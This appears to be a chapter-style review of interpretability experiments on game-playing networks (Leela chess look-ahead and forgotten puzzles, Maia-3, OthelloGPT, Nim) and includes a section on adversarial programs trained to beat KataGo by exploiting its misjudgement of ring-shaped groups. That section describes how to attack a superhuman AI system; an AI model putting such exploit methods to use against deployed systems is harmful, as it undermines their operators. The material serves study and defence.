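A probe can show that a network's activations correlate with some information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change some of the activations while the network processes a position and see what happens to its policy. The board stays the same, so any change in the policy must come from the altered activations.

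### Ablation, patching and steering in one position

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with a position in which White can force checkmate. White's knight moves to g6 with check, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate by moving from d4 to h4. The network, a Leela transformer older than BT4, is given only the starting position and correctly rates the knight move highest. It may have taken the rook move into account, or it may have learned that knight sacrifices of this kind tend to work.

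In a transformer, the numbers for one square can affect another square only through attention. Each layer of this network has 24 attention heads. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information passes from one to the other, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights.

Ablation removes the output of one part of the network, usually by setting it to zero. For example, a researcher could ablate the single weight that lets an attention head pass information from h4, where the rook will land, to g6, where the knight is about to go. If this makes the knight move less likely, the connection was contributing to that move.

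Activation patching replaces activations instead of deleting them. The researcher first makes a small change to the board, in this case on h6, that stops the network from favouring the knight move. The researcher runs the network on this altered position and records its activations for h4 at one layer. The researcher then runs the network on the original position, but replaces the h4 activations at that layer with the recorded ones. If the knight move becomes less likely, the h4 activations contain information that differs between the two positions and affects the network's choice of move.

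Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction:

new activations = old activations + α · a · W

W is the direction that represents a feature, a is how strongly the feature is active, and α is a number the researcher chooses. Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution, −2 reverses it, and a positive value strengthens it. In this position, a researcher could weaken a feature that represents a rook attack on h4 and check whether the network becomes less likely to play the knight move.

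Jenner and colleagues measure such effects in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. A fall of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%.

### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that a network would struggle to solve by recognising familiar patterns. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line for both sides. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve. They also discarded those that the main network failed, because it would be unclear which future moves to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

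They also used the weaker network to choose the altered boards for patching. From many small random changes, they kept those that had a large effect on the stronger network's preferred move and little effect on the weaker network. Patching with these boards should identify what lets the stronger network solve puzzles that the weaker one can't.

In early layers, patching had the largest effect on the altered square, the only place where the two inputs differ. In late layers, it had the largest effect on the square where the first move lands, because the network calculates a move's probability from the squares the move connects. In the middle layers, the square of the player's next move became important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares averaged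 0.55.

Attention head 12 in layer 12 had a much larger effect than any other head. It often passes information from the square of the player's next move to the square of the current one. Zeroing the weight for that one connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This did far more damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. The effect was smaller in the remaining puzzles, so the network must have other ways of passing the information on.

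The researchers also found heads whose weights follow the moves of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. Suppose the player's next move puts a rook on h4. Blocking the information that the rook heads pass on from h4 should hide the consequences of that move from the rest of the network. In puzzles with longer solutions, blocking the matching heads lowered the log odds of the first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

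Finally, they trained a probe to find the destination of the player's next move. It gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U · h(y)) · (V · h(first)) + c

where h(y) is the list of activations for y, h(first) is the list for the square where the current move lands, and training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. The probe picks the square with the highest score. After layer 12 it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters. Together with the patching and ablation results, this makes a good case that the network represents a move it has not yet reached and uses it to choose the current one.

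The evidence that Leela looks ahead is limited to the puzzles Jenner and colleagues selected. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker when the reply went elsewhere. They do not suggest that Leela looks ahead in every position, and a quiet position such as the Ruy Lopez does not force a particular sequence of replies.

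### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extends these experiments to longer puzzles. It counts each side's moves separately, so the player makes the first, third, fifth and seventh moves. In most kinds of puzzle, patching the activations at the square of the fifth move affected the network's choice of first move. A probe did much worse on the seventh move, though still better than on a random network, and the paper places the limit of the network's look-ahead at about that move.

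The same study sorts puzzles by which moves share a destination. Head 12 of layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the player then moves elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. The head also matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in those that don't. But the head responds to the same arrangement of captures whether it occurs at the start of the line or two moves later, which suggests a mechanism more general than a set of separate tricks.

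One of its experiments more closely resembles the choice between 3...Nf6 and 3...a6. The study collected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. This suggests that the moves following each candidate affect the network's choice, although both lines were still short tactical sequences.

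The study acknowledges that its results cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned that h4 is a dangerous square for a rook when a pawn on h7 can be lured away, and that pattern would also make h4 important. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that even when a network does look ahead, learned preferences in later layers can override the move that look-ahead favors.

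### Splitting the layers into features

Jenner and colleagues knew in advance what they were looking for, whereas *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, published in April 2026, starts from the network's components. Single activations are hard to interpret because a network represents more things than it has activations, and each activation helps represent several of them. The researchers therefore trained replacements for both parts of each BT4 layer, the attention and the part that processes each square separately. Each replacement learns to reproduce the original part's output using 16,384 features, of which only 30 may be active on a square.

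Three chess players, rated above 2,100, 2,000 and 1,000, scored samples of these features from 1 to 5 for consistency and complexity. Consistency is how much the positions that activate a feature have in common, and complexity is how sophisticated that shared element is.

| What the players rated | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Features that replace the square-by-square part | 4.15 | 2.25 |
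| Features that replace attention | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| The network's original units | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The new features are much easier to interpret than the original units. The researchers wrote rules for some of them and checked the rules against the positions where the features were active. A feature for an opposing knight matched its rule perfectly. For a feature representing a checkmate threat by the opposing queen, 67% of the squares where it was active fitted its rule, and it was active on only 10% of all the squares that fitted the rule. A short label for a tactical feature is therefore often only a rough description.

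The researchers traced the computation behind a move by removing features one at a time and recording how the move's probability changed. In their main example, they kept the 200 most influential features and linked two of them if removing the earlier one changed the later one by more than a tenth. In a position with the same knight sacrifice on g6, they found a group of rook-attack features on h4 and a later feature that carried the information to g6. This agrees with the result Jenner and colleagues got using a different method.

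The traces for the network's two preferred moves shared few influential features. The overlap averaged 7%, and less than 2% when the network strongly favoured one of the moves. If this holds in the opening, the features behind 3...Nf6 will be largely different from those behind 3...a6, so explaining the network's preference for one will not explain its preference for the other.

### A missed checkmate

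The most detailed case in the paper is a position that BT4 gets wrong. White can checkmate at once by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. The policy assigns this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture on g7 35.8%. Such errors are rare, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search.

Two interventions show that the network represents much of what makes the checkmate work. When the researchers reversed the features that carry the bishop's support from d3 to h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 0.7%. Black's rook on f7 defends the knight on g7, but the knight blocks it from protecting the pawn on h7. When the researchers copied the feature for the rook's defence from g7 to h7, as if the rook did protect the pawn, the probability fell to 9.3%.

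Taking White's own pawn on g2 off the board made the network choose the checkmate, which was surprising because the pawn plays no part in it. Leaving the pawn there but removing the feature that detects it had the same effect. The table gives the probability of each move, with the network's raw score in brackets. Each probability is proportional to e^score.

| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | Pawn feature removed |
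|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% (2.04) | 91.7% (3.59) | 90.6% (3.53) |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% (2.26) | 0.3% (−2.29) | 1.2% (−0.79) |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% (1.95) | 0.6% (−1.42) | 0.3% (−2.24) |

The g2 pawn protects White's queen on h3 and shields the king. The researchers attribute the error to the network overrating this defence, which leads it to treat the position as safe and miss an immediate win.

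The raw scores also fit another explanation, that the network has no fixation on defence and is correctly judging a different position. Without the pawn, the score of the checkmate rises by 1.55, but the scores of the two rival moves fall by 4.55 and 3.37. Most of the change comes from the rivals' lower scores, and at least one of those moves may really be worse on the new board, where the queen has lost its protector and the column in front of White's king is open.

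The individual steps of the proposed explanation also have small effects. Reversing a feature that tends to be more active when the queen is protected raised the probability of the checkmate by 3.6 percentage points. Making g7 look vulnerable to a rook lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. By comparison, removing the pawn feature had raised the probability of the checkmate by about 62 points. The experiment shows that the network's representation of the pawn strongly affects its choice of move, but the reason is uncertain.

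### Maia-3 and the knight-fork head

Maia-3, the network that predicts human moves, learned from fast games on Lichess and takes the players' ratings as input along with the position. Monroe and colleagues represent each rating as a point on a straight line between two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5,000. A researcher can therefore make the network imitate a beginner or an expert by changing the ratings, without changing its parameters.

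Litman used the smallest version to study knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once and wins the queen. One tool was the logit lens, which shows the move scores the network would give if its computation stopped at an earlier layer. The fork's score jumped at the attention stage of layer 5 in about 92% of positions. The second-best move's score jumped there in only about 18%, so the jump is not simply a general feature of good moves.

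Litman then ablated the heads in that layer one by one. With head 5 removed, the fork's score fell by 2.94 on average, and the fork lost first place in 62 of 100 positions. Removing any other head in the layer lowered the score by at most 0.14 and displaced the fork from first place in at most 11 positions. This suggested that head 5 was a fork detector, but every move in the test was a knight move. Litman pointed out this gap and went on to test other moves.

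| Move | Average change in its score when head 5 is removed |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | −2.94 |
| Pawn fork of king and queen | +0.10 |
| Good knight move that makes a threat | −0.67 |
| Good knight move that attacks nothing new | −0.30 |
| Bad knight move that makes a threat | +0.27 |
| Bad knight move that attacks nothing new | +0.78 |

A negative figure means the head had been supporting the move, and a positive figure means it had been suppressing the move. The head has almost no effect on pawn forks, so it is not a general fork detector. Litman now says that it evaluates knight moves and that its most distinctive role is suppressing pointless ones.

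This description has weaknesses too. Litman counted a knight move as good if it was the network's first choice, and the network gave the bad ones a probability of at most 2%. Parts of a network tend to support the moves it prefers, which may explain some of the difference between good and bad moves. The difference among bad moves is better evidence, because the head suppresses aimless ones almost three times as strongly as the others. Forks still show the largest effect, so calling suppression the head's main role assumes that aimless moves matter more, perhaps because they are available in almost every position.

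The first reading was wrong because Litman had chosen positions that contained the pattern the head was named after. Ablation can show that a part is necessary for forks, but a part that handles all knight moves is also necessary for knight forks. The same mistake would be easy to make in the Ruy Lopez, where 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, is a knight move and 3...a6 is a pawn move. If removing a head switched a network from 3...Nf6 to 3...a6, a researcher who had looked only at this position might call it the Berlin head. To justify the name, the researcher would have to show that the head has little effect on knight moves in other positions.

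### Deeper layers at higher ratings

A part's role can also depend on the rating that Maia-3 imitates. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used a larger version with eight layers of 16 heads and ablated every head at 19 settings from 700 to 2,500. The study summarises where the important heads are by an average depth:

depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

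A head's effect is the absolute change in a move's score when that head is removed, and the sums run over all 128 heads. From the lowest setting to the highest, the depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It rose at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces.

Growing confidence in a strong move cannot fully explain the increase in depth. The depth also increased for quiet moves, and it increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers for blunders, even though the network became less likely to play them as the rating rose. The increase was no larger for harder puzzles, with similar results for checkmates in one, two and three moves, so a deeper layer in the network does not imply a longer line of play.

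For knight forks, the shift came mostly from two heads in later layers. Their effects grew four- to eightfold, and together they came to account for 30% of the total. A head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating, so its share shrank. Maia-3 might therefore give the same reply to the Ruy Lopez at 1,200 and at 2,200 while relying on its heads to different degrees, in which case an ablation at one rating might poorly explain the reply at the other.

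### Local rules in an Othello network

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. OthelloGPT is a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from random games. It receives only the list of moves and must infer the board from them. Earlier research showed that probes can read the board from the model's activations, and that editing those activations to represent a different board changes which moves the model predicts.

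*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) argues that the network works out the board by combining many independent rules, each for a small area. For example, one unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved to A4. The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, because the discs on B4 and C4 may belong to the other player, and later layers then have to correct the result. Other units detect arrangements that make one particular move legal.

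A follow-up with some of the same researchers, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), tested the idea on a larger scale. The researchers tried to predict each unit's activation from the board with a short series of yes-or-no questions, which worked well for 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5. They then took squares that can be legal moves for different reasons, such as a line along a diagonal or a row, and ablated only the units for one of these lines.

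For the 48 squares outside the central area, the targeted move fell below a tenth of its original probability in 34% of cases. When the same square was legal because of the other line, this happened in 8% of cases. The units therefore do roughly what their rules describe. But in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms involved.

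According to Singh and colleagues, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) identifies circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board, which does not fit the idea that the network uses separate local rules.

A reader of the 2024 post argued that a compact method may not be available to OthelloGPT because of its design. A person can update a finished board after each move, but a transformer finishes computing the board state for every past move at the same late layer. It therefore can't use one finished board to compute the next and has to work with partial estimates. Another reader agreed that a bag of heuristics could be close to the best that this design allows. If so, OthelloGPT's reliance on local rules is weak evidence about networks that receive the board directly, as Leela does. OthelloGPT was also trained on random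 games, so it predicts legal moves without favoring stronger ones.

### What rules or look-ahead would mean for a habit

Suppose a program regularly plays the Berlin Defence (3...Nf6 in the Ruy Lopez) because dozens of local rules each make the move more likely. One rule might respond to an undefended pawn on e4, another to a knight that has not yet moved, and another to a bishop on b5. "It likes the Berlin" would then be a true summary, but no single part of the network would correspond to it. Removing any one rule might lower the move's probability only slightly. The rules might also keep raising that probability after a change in a distant part of the board had made the move bad.

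If the program instead represents what follows 3...Nf6 and uses it to choose the move, changing the continuation should change how likely it is to play the move. For example, a change that spoils White's best reply should make 3...Nf6 more likely, even if nothing near the knight has changed. Describing the program in terms of goals would then be worthwhile by Bennett's standard.

A network can combine rules and look-ahead. Leela's look-ahead depends on the arrangement of captures and on whether checkmate is near, so it may consist of many learned patterns that deal with future moves. Each preference needs its own evidence of whether it comes from rules or look-ahead, so evidence from sacrifices does not show where a preference for an opening comes from.

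### Unnatural states and scattered effects

When the researchers copied the rook's defence to h7, they put BT4 into a state that no position would produce, because other activations still represented a board on which the rook could not reach that square. A network's response to such a contradiction may show little about how it normally works. Patching uses activations from a real position, so each is more plausible on its own, but the network still ends up with a mixture of activations from two boards. Zeroing a head's output can be just as unnatural if that output is never close to zero in ordinary play.

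A small effect does not prove that a part is unimportant, either. In the missed checkmate, blocking the bishop's support in three features lowered the move's probability only from 28.8% to 23.4%, although reversing the same features nearly eliminated the move. Several layers held similar information, so the network could partly do without any one source. Patching one square at a time has the same limitation. In Leela, it showed no strong effect for the opponent's replies, even though probes could read them.

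Tracing features adds its own error because the replacement layers copy the original layers imperfectly. Some explain little more than 60% of the variation in the original layer's output, and the trace leaves out the rest.

There are also few detailed cases. The experiments on look-ahead covered thousands of puzzles, but the account of the missed checkmate concerns one position, and the knight head is one of many in a small network. None of these studies examines an opening preference. A researcher could compare the Ruy Lopez with the same position but with White's bishop on c4 instead of b5, where 3...a6 no longer attacks it. Patching activations from the second position into the first, square by square and layer by layer, would show where in the network the bishop's position affects the choice between 3...a6 and 3...Nf6. Repeating this on networks from several training runs could show whether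 those with opposite preferences process the bishop differently, or process it the same way but weigh the result differently.

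## Positions in which the usual move is wrong

In most positions, a good general preference and an exact calculation lead to the same move. In the Ruy Lopez, for example, one network might play the Berlin Defence (3...Nf6) because it usually works, and another because it has calculated the consequences. Since both play the same move, an experimenter can tell them apart only in positions where the usual move is wrong.

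Suppose the experimenter moves White's pawn from g2 to g5 before Black replies. Now 3...Nf6 loses a knight for a pawn, because the g-pawn can capture on f6. If the network still plays the move, it is probably following its general preference. Avoiding the move may mean that it calculated the capture, or that it learned another general pattern, such as keeping pieces off squares that pawns attack.

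A wrong move is not conclusive either, because a network that calculates can still make mistakes. It helps to know whether the network's errors tend to be the usual kind of move, and whether the right answer is present inside the network. Researchers have studied these questions in chess, Go and the mathematical game Nim.

### Chess puzzles solved and then lost

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a revision of a paper released in August 2025 as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examines the Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead. The paper mainly uses the logit lens. The network has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. To read the policy at layer 10, the researchers set the outputs of all later layers to zero, keep the steps that rescale the activations, and pass the result to the branch that computes the policy.

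In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. The network gives this capture a probability of 46% after layer 0, 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13 and 6% in the final output. Its highest-ranked move is a quiet queen move to c8, at 37%. Yet its value estimate gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and 0.3% after the move to c8.

In the paper, a puzzle is called "forgotten" when an earlier layer of the network ranks the right move first but the final output does not. The network solved 88.6% of 10,000 ordinary Lichess puzzles, and the paper's figures imply that roughly 450 of the rest were forgotten.

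For a larger sample, the researchers filtered Lichess puzzles as Jenner and colleagues had, keeping those that a weaker network could not solve. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability of more than 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. A comparison set contained 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

A sacrifice occurs in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, meaning the player's material falls below its starting level at some point in the solution. The right first move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of cases the network replaces it with a quiet move.

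That last figure is weak evidence of a preference for quiet moves. Most legal moves in a typical position are quiet, so a network that misses a capture will often choose a quiet move even without such a preference. The ordinary puzzles offer a more informative comparison, since 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, against 26% of the solved ones.

The earlier layers may also have found some solutions by luck. In a tournament between the layers, the policy read from layer 10 was rated 1,082 Elo, and the full network was rated 2,268. The early layers favour captures, so they will sometimes choose a winning sacrifice only because it is a capture. The queen's capture on f1 was already the top move after layer 0, when the network had done little of its computation.

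### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

To check whether the network had worked out the solutions, the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The results were similar but somewhat weaker. A probe could identify the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Patching that move's square in the middle and late layers again affected the network's choice of first move.

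In the queen puzzle, the researchers cut the single connection that carries information back to f1 from the square where the player's next move lands. The probability of the right move, the capture, fell from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the small probability it had before the cut depended partly on look-ahead.

The most direct test covers 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the same connection displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% for cutting all the other connections in that attention head. Also cutting the matching connection in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control.

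Look-ahead was therefore necessary for a substantial share of these solutions. The true share may be higher because the information can also take other paths, but some solutions may still have come from a simple tendency to capture.

### Steering against safety

The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they calculated how much each layer's preferred moves change one of Stockfish's scores, such as the score for king safety:

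preference = Σ p(m) · (score after m − score before m)

Here p(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and the sum runs over all legal moves. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 40 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 20, its preference is 22 points.

Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers tended to favor creating threats and exposing the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

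The researchers then steered the network against these late preferences. They calculated which direction in the activations would make the final policy give more weight to the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13. They chose the strength of the push using the ordinary puzzles and tested it on the forgotten ones, after removing 53 puzzles that appeared in both sets. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, while pushing in random directions helped much less.

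This is good evidence that a tendency towards safety contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that steering only releases solutions the network has already found. In the ordinary puzzles, steering gained 519 solutions and lost 129. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, and these made up nearly half the gain. Aggressive moves often solve puzzles, so a more aggressive network would solve more of them even if no layer had found the answer.

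The researchers checked whether steering merely promotes captures, checks and sacrifices. Concepts closely tied to these moves tended to steer better. However, three of the four safety-related concepts steered better than this link predicted, and the concept of the opponent's threats exceeded the prediction by the most.

A different experiment supports the idea of a late override. Steering at layer 2 worked almost as well as steering at layer 13, but about three quarters of the gain in log odds for the right move appeared only in the final layer. The early steering changed what the final layer did more than it strengthened the solution in the layers before it.

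### What the training search would have taught

The errors might come from the search that Leela's policy learns to imitate. If that search also chose quiet moves in these positions, the network would be copying it.

The researchers tested this by running the search on every puzzle with the settings used to generate the network's training games. In the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, and the right move had the most visits in 99.4% of them. If these positions had come up in training, the policy would nearly always have been trained towards the right move.

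The policy at layer 13 was closer to this target than the final policy in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. The researchers selected the forgotten puzzles because the final policy gets them wrong, so any comparison on them favours the earlier layer. The result therefore does not mean that removing the last layer would improve the network. In the solved puzzles, the last layer raised the median probability of the right move from 46.9% to 79.5%.

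They also ran the full engine with its normal settings, using the policy from either layer. The table shows how often the engine played the right first move in forgotten puzzles.

| Positions searched | Final policy | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Search corrects nearly all the errors because the network usually evaluates the position as winning once the right move is on the board. Its average estimate of the player's winning chance rises from 21.6% before the move to 75.6% after it. A search needs to try the sacrifice only a few times to show that the policy has underrated it.

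### How far training explains the preference

The preference for safety was probably learned, since Leela's developers did not program a rule about safe play into the network and its parameters came from training. The late layers show the preference in ordinary games as well as in puzzles. Other Leela networks, of different sizes and from different stages of the project, also forget puzzles, although the researchers ran the steering and look-ahead experiments on only one network.

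The researchers suggest that the network learned to prefer safe moves because they were usually right in training, and that it carried this preference over to rare positions where a sacrifice wins. The results fit this account, but all the experiments use finished networks, so they do not show which training games produced the preference or when it appeared. They also do not explain how the final layer carries out the override. The networks all rescale the activations after each step, and the developers have not released a Leela network with the more common arrangement for comparison.

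Researchers could test the explanation by continuing to train two copies of a network, one with extra positions in which a sacrifice wins and the other with an equal number of ordinary positions. If only the first copy stopped forgetting new puzzles, the shortage of positions in which a sacrifice wins would be a likely cause. Comparing earlier checkpoints could show whether the preference for safety grew gradually or appeared together with look-ahead.

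### Ring-shaped groups in Go

In Go, connected stones can only be captured together. Sometimes a group forms a ring around a few opposing stones. The Go program KataGo badly misjudges such groups. It can keep playing elsewhere while its own large ring is surrounded, until the opponent captures the ring.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues found this weakness by training a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The attacking program learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

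The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, which makes KataGo far stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million simulations per move.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player. It lost to one of the researchers, an amateur, and ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games on a public server. It therefore won by exploiting a specific weakness.

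In a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The attacker built a small group that looked dead, led KataGo to form a ring around it, and slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move as late as move 189. In many games, its estimate remained above 99% until just before the capture.

The error does not depend on an exact sequence of moves. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games. The player also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, normally a hopeless handicap.

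More search helped in some positions. With 500,000 simulations, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made the losing mistake with 1,600. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million simulations per move, it did not find a winning move even with a billion. This is probably because the search relies on the network's value estimates. The network rates the ring as safe until a line reaches the capture or comes close to it.

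Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations in two positions that differed by a single stone, so the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels differed sharply. A channel is a set of activations with one number for each point on the board. A later KataGo network, trained to resist the attack, differed from the original in mostly the same channels.

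This suggests where the network begins to treat the two rings differently, but it doesn't show what the network computes there. A stronger test would be to copy the activations of these channels from the broken ring into the complete one. If KataGo then defended its stones, the channels would be part of the reason it otherwise fails to.

### Training against the attack

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it have trouble judging rings, which rarely occur in normal games. If rarity were the only cause, training on rings should fix the problem.

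In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network when the network used 4,096 simulations per move.

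Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. For one defence, they alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker for nine rounds, and KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against the defended networks.

| Defended network | Simulations per move by KataGo | Games won by the attacker |
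|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, final attacker from the same series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The table shows that none of the defences removed the weakness, but it can't be used to rank them because the attackers had different amounts of training. The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues tested, so their results may not hold for KataGo networks trained since.

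All these attacks used rings, which differed in size, location and the stones inside them. People find the variants about equally easy to handle. KataGo usually learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, but a new variant could defeat it again. It seems to have learned something about particular kinds of ring but not a general way to judge them.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer. A ring attack beat that program too, so the convolutional design cannot be the only cause. They consider self-play another likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits the error. Policy confounding could contribute in the same way. This experiment doesn't directly support either explanation, since both networks learned through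 self-play. Training the same design on human games and then attacking it would be a useful comparison.

The defended networks had other weaknesses. One attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations per move. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recapturing. Training a program against one kind of wrong move does not ensure that it will work out unfamiliar positions.

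### A simple rule that self-play misses

In chess and Go, experimenters need strong engines or expert analysis to establish the right move, but Nim has an exact rule for finding it. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find a winning move, a player writes the heap sizes in binary, counts the ones in each column, and looks for a move that makes every count even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the binary numbers are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001, and the columns contain one, two, two and five ones. Removing the whole heap of nine is a winning move because it leaves zero, two, two and four, which are all even.

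In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. They distinguish a champion, which can win from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position. A champion can rely on steering the game into familiar positions.

With five heaps, the program gave the winning first move a probability of 97.9%. But when the heap of seven was down to five counters, its policy gave a probability of 97.4% to removing eight counters from the heap of nine, although the only winning move is to remove seven. A search of more than four million simulations explored the winning move only about nine times, judging by the share of visits in the paper.

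The program's general accuracy fell quickly as the game grew. After training, its value estimates were correct about the winning side in about 90% of positions with five heaps, just over 60% with six, and close to chance with seven. In the starting position with seven heaps, the policy gave nearly equal probabilities to all moves, and the program did not find any of the three winning moves even after more than four million simulations.

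The rule is hard for a neural network to learn because it depends on parity (whether a number is odd or even). Seeing most of a chess board usually gives a good idea of who is ahead, but in Nim one hidden heap can make the rest uninformative, because changing that heap can turn a won position into a lost one. Early self-play also produces misleading training results, because weak players often lose from winning positions.

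Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to separate the network's weaknesses from those of self-play. In one, they replaced the network with tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position in five-heap Nim. The tables' policy was about twice as accurate as the network's, so self-play could produce useful policy targets at this size. But their value estimates were only about as accurate as the network's, which suggests that the network's main weakness was in choosing moves.

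In the other experiment, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy was to remove one counter at a time, and the program learned it within ten rounds of training. This fits the parity explanation, but the new game is also much simpler in other respects. A game of similar complexity that did not depend on parity would be a fairer comparison.

The failure also may not extend to every design. Zhou and Riis used a small network that reads the heaps in order, although the order of the heaps does not matter in Nim. They acknowledge that another design might do better and do not claim that AlphaZero-style programs can never master the game.

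### Shared causes and different failures

All three programs do well in positions that are common in their own games, but much worse in some that are rare in those games or that follow an unfamiliar rule. Researchers found most of these failures by looking for them, so the error rates do not show how often the programs go wrong in ordinary play.

The programs differ in how much of the right answer they compute. In many forgotten puzzles, Leela's activations contain the solution, and its value estimate shows the win one move later. KataGo can detect that a ring is lost when capture is close, but often too late to save it. In seven-heap Nim, neither the network's policy nor its value estimate is useful.

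How reliably search finds the right move affects whether ordinary training could correct the error. If a forgotten puzzle came up, Leela's search would usually supply the right move as a training target. KataGo's search can miss the right move, and in self-play its opponent may not exploit the mistake because it has the same weakness. On larger Nim boards, poor estimates lead to poor searches and unreliable game results, which become the next training data.

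The word "habit" also fits some of the three cases better than others. Leela tends towards safe moves in many positions, and this can lead it to pass over a better move. KataGo's neglect of its surrounded stones may follow from a wrong estimate of their safety, without a separate preference for playing elsewhere. In seven-heap Nim, the policy assigns nearly equal probabilities to the opening moves, so there is hardly a usual move to explain.

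Even in chess, a preference for safety does not explain every error. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish in which a quiet rook move forces checkmate in five. An older Leela network favoured a rook check instead, and a search of more than a million positions did not find the checkmate. Judged only by the missed win, this error would look like a forgotten puzzle, but the network had chosen the more forcing move.
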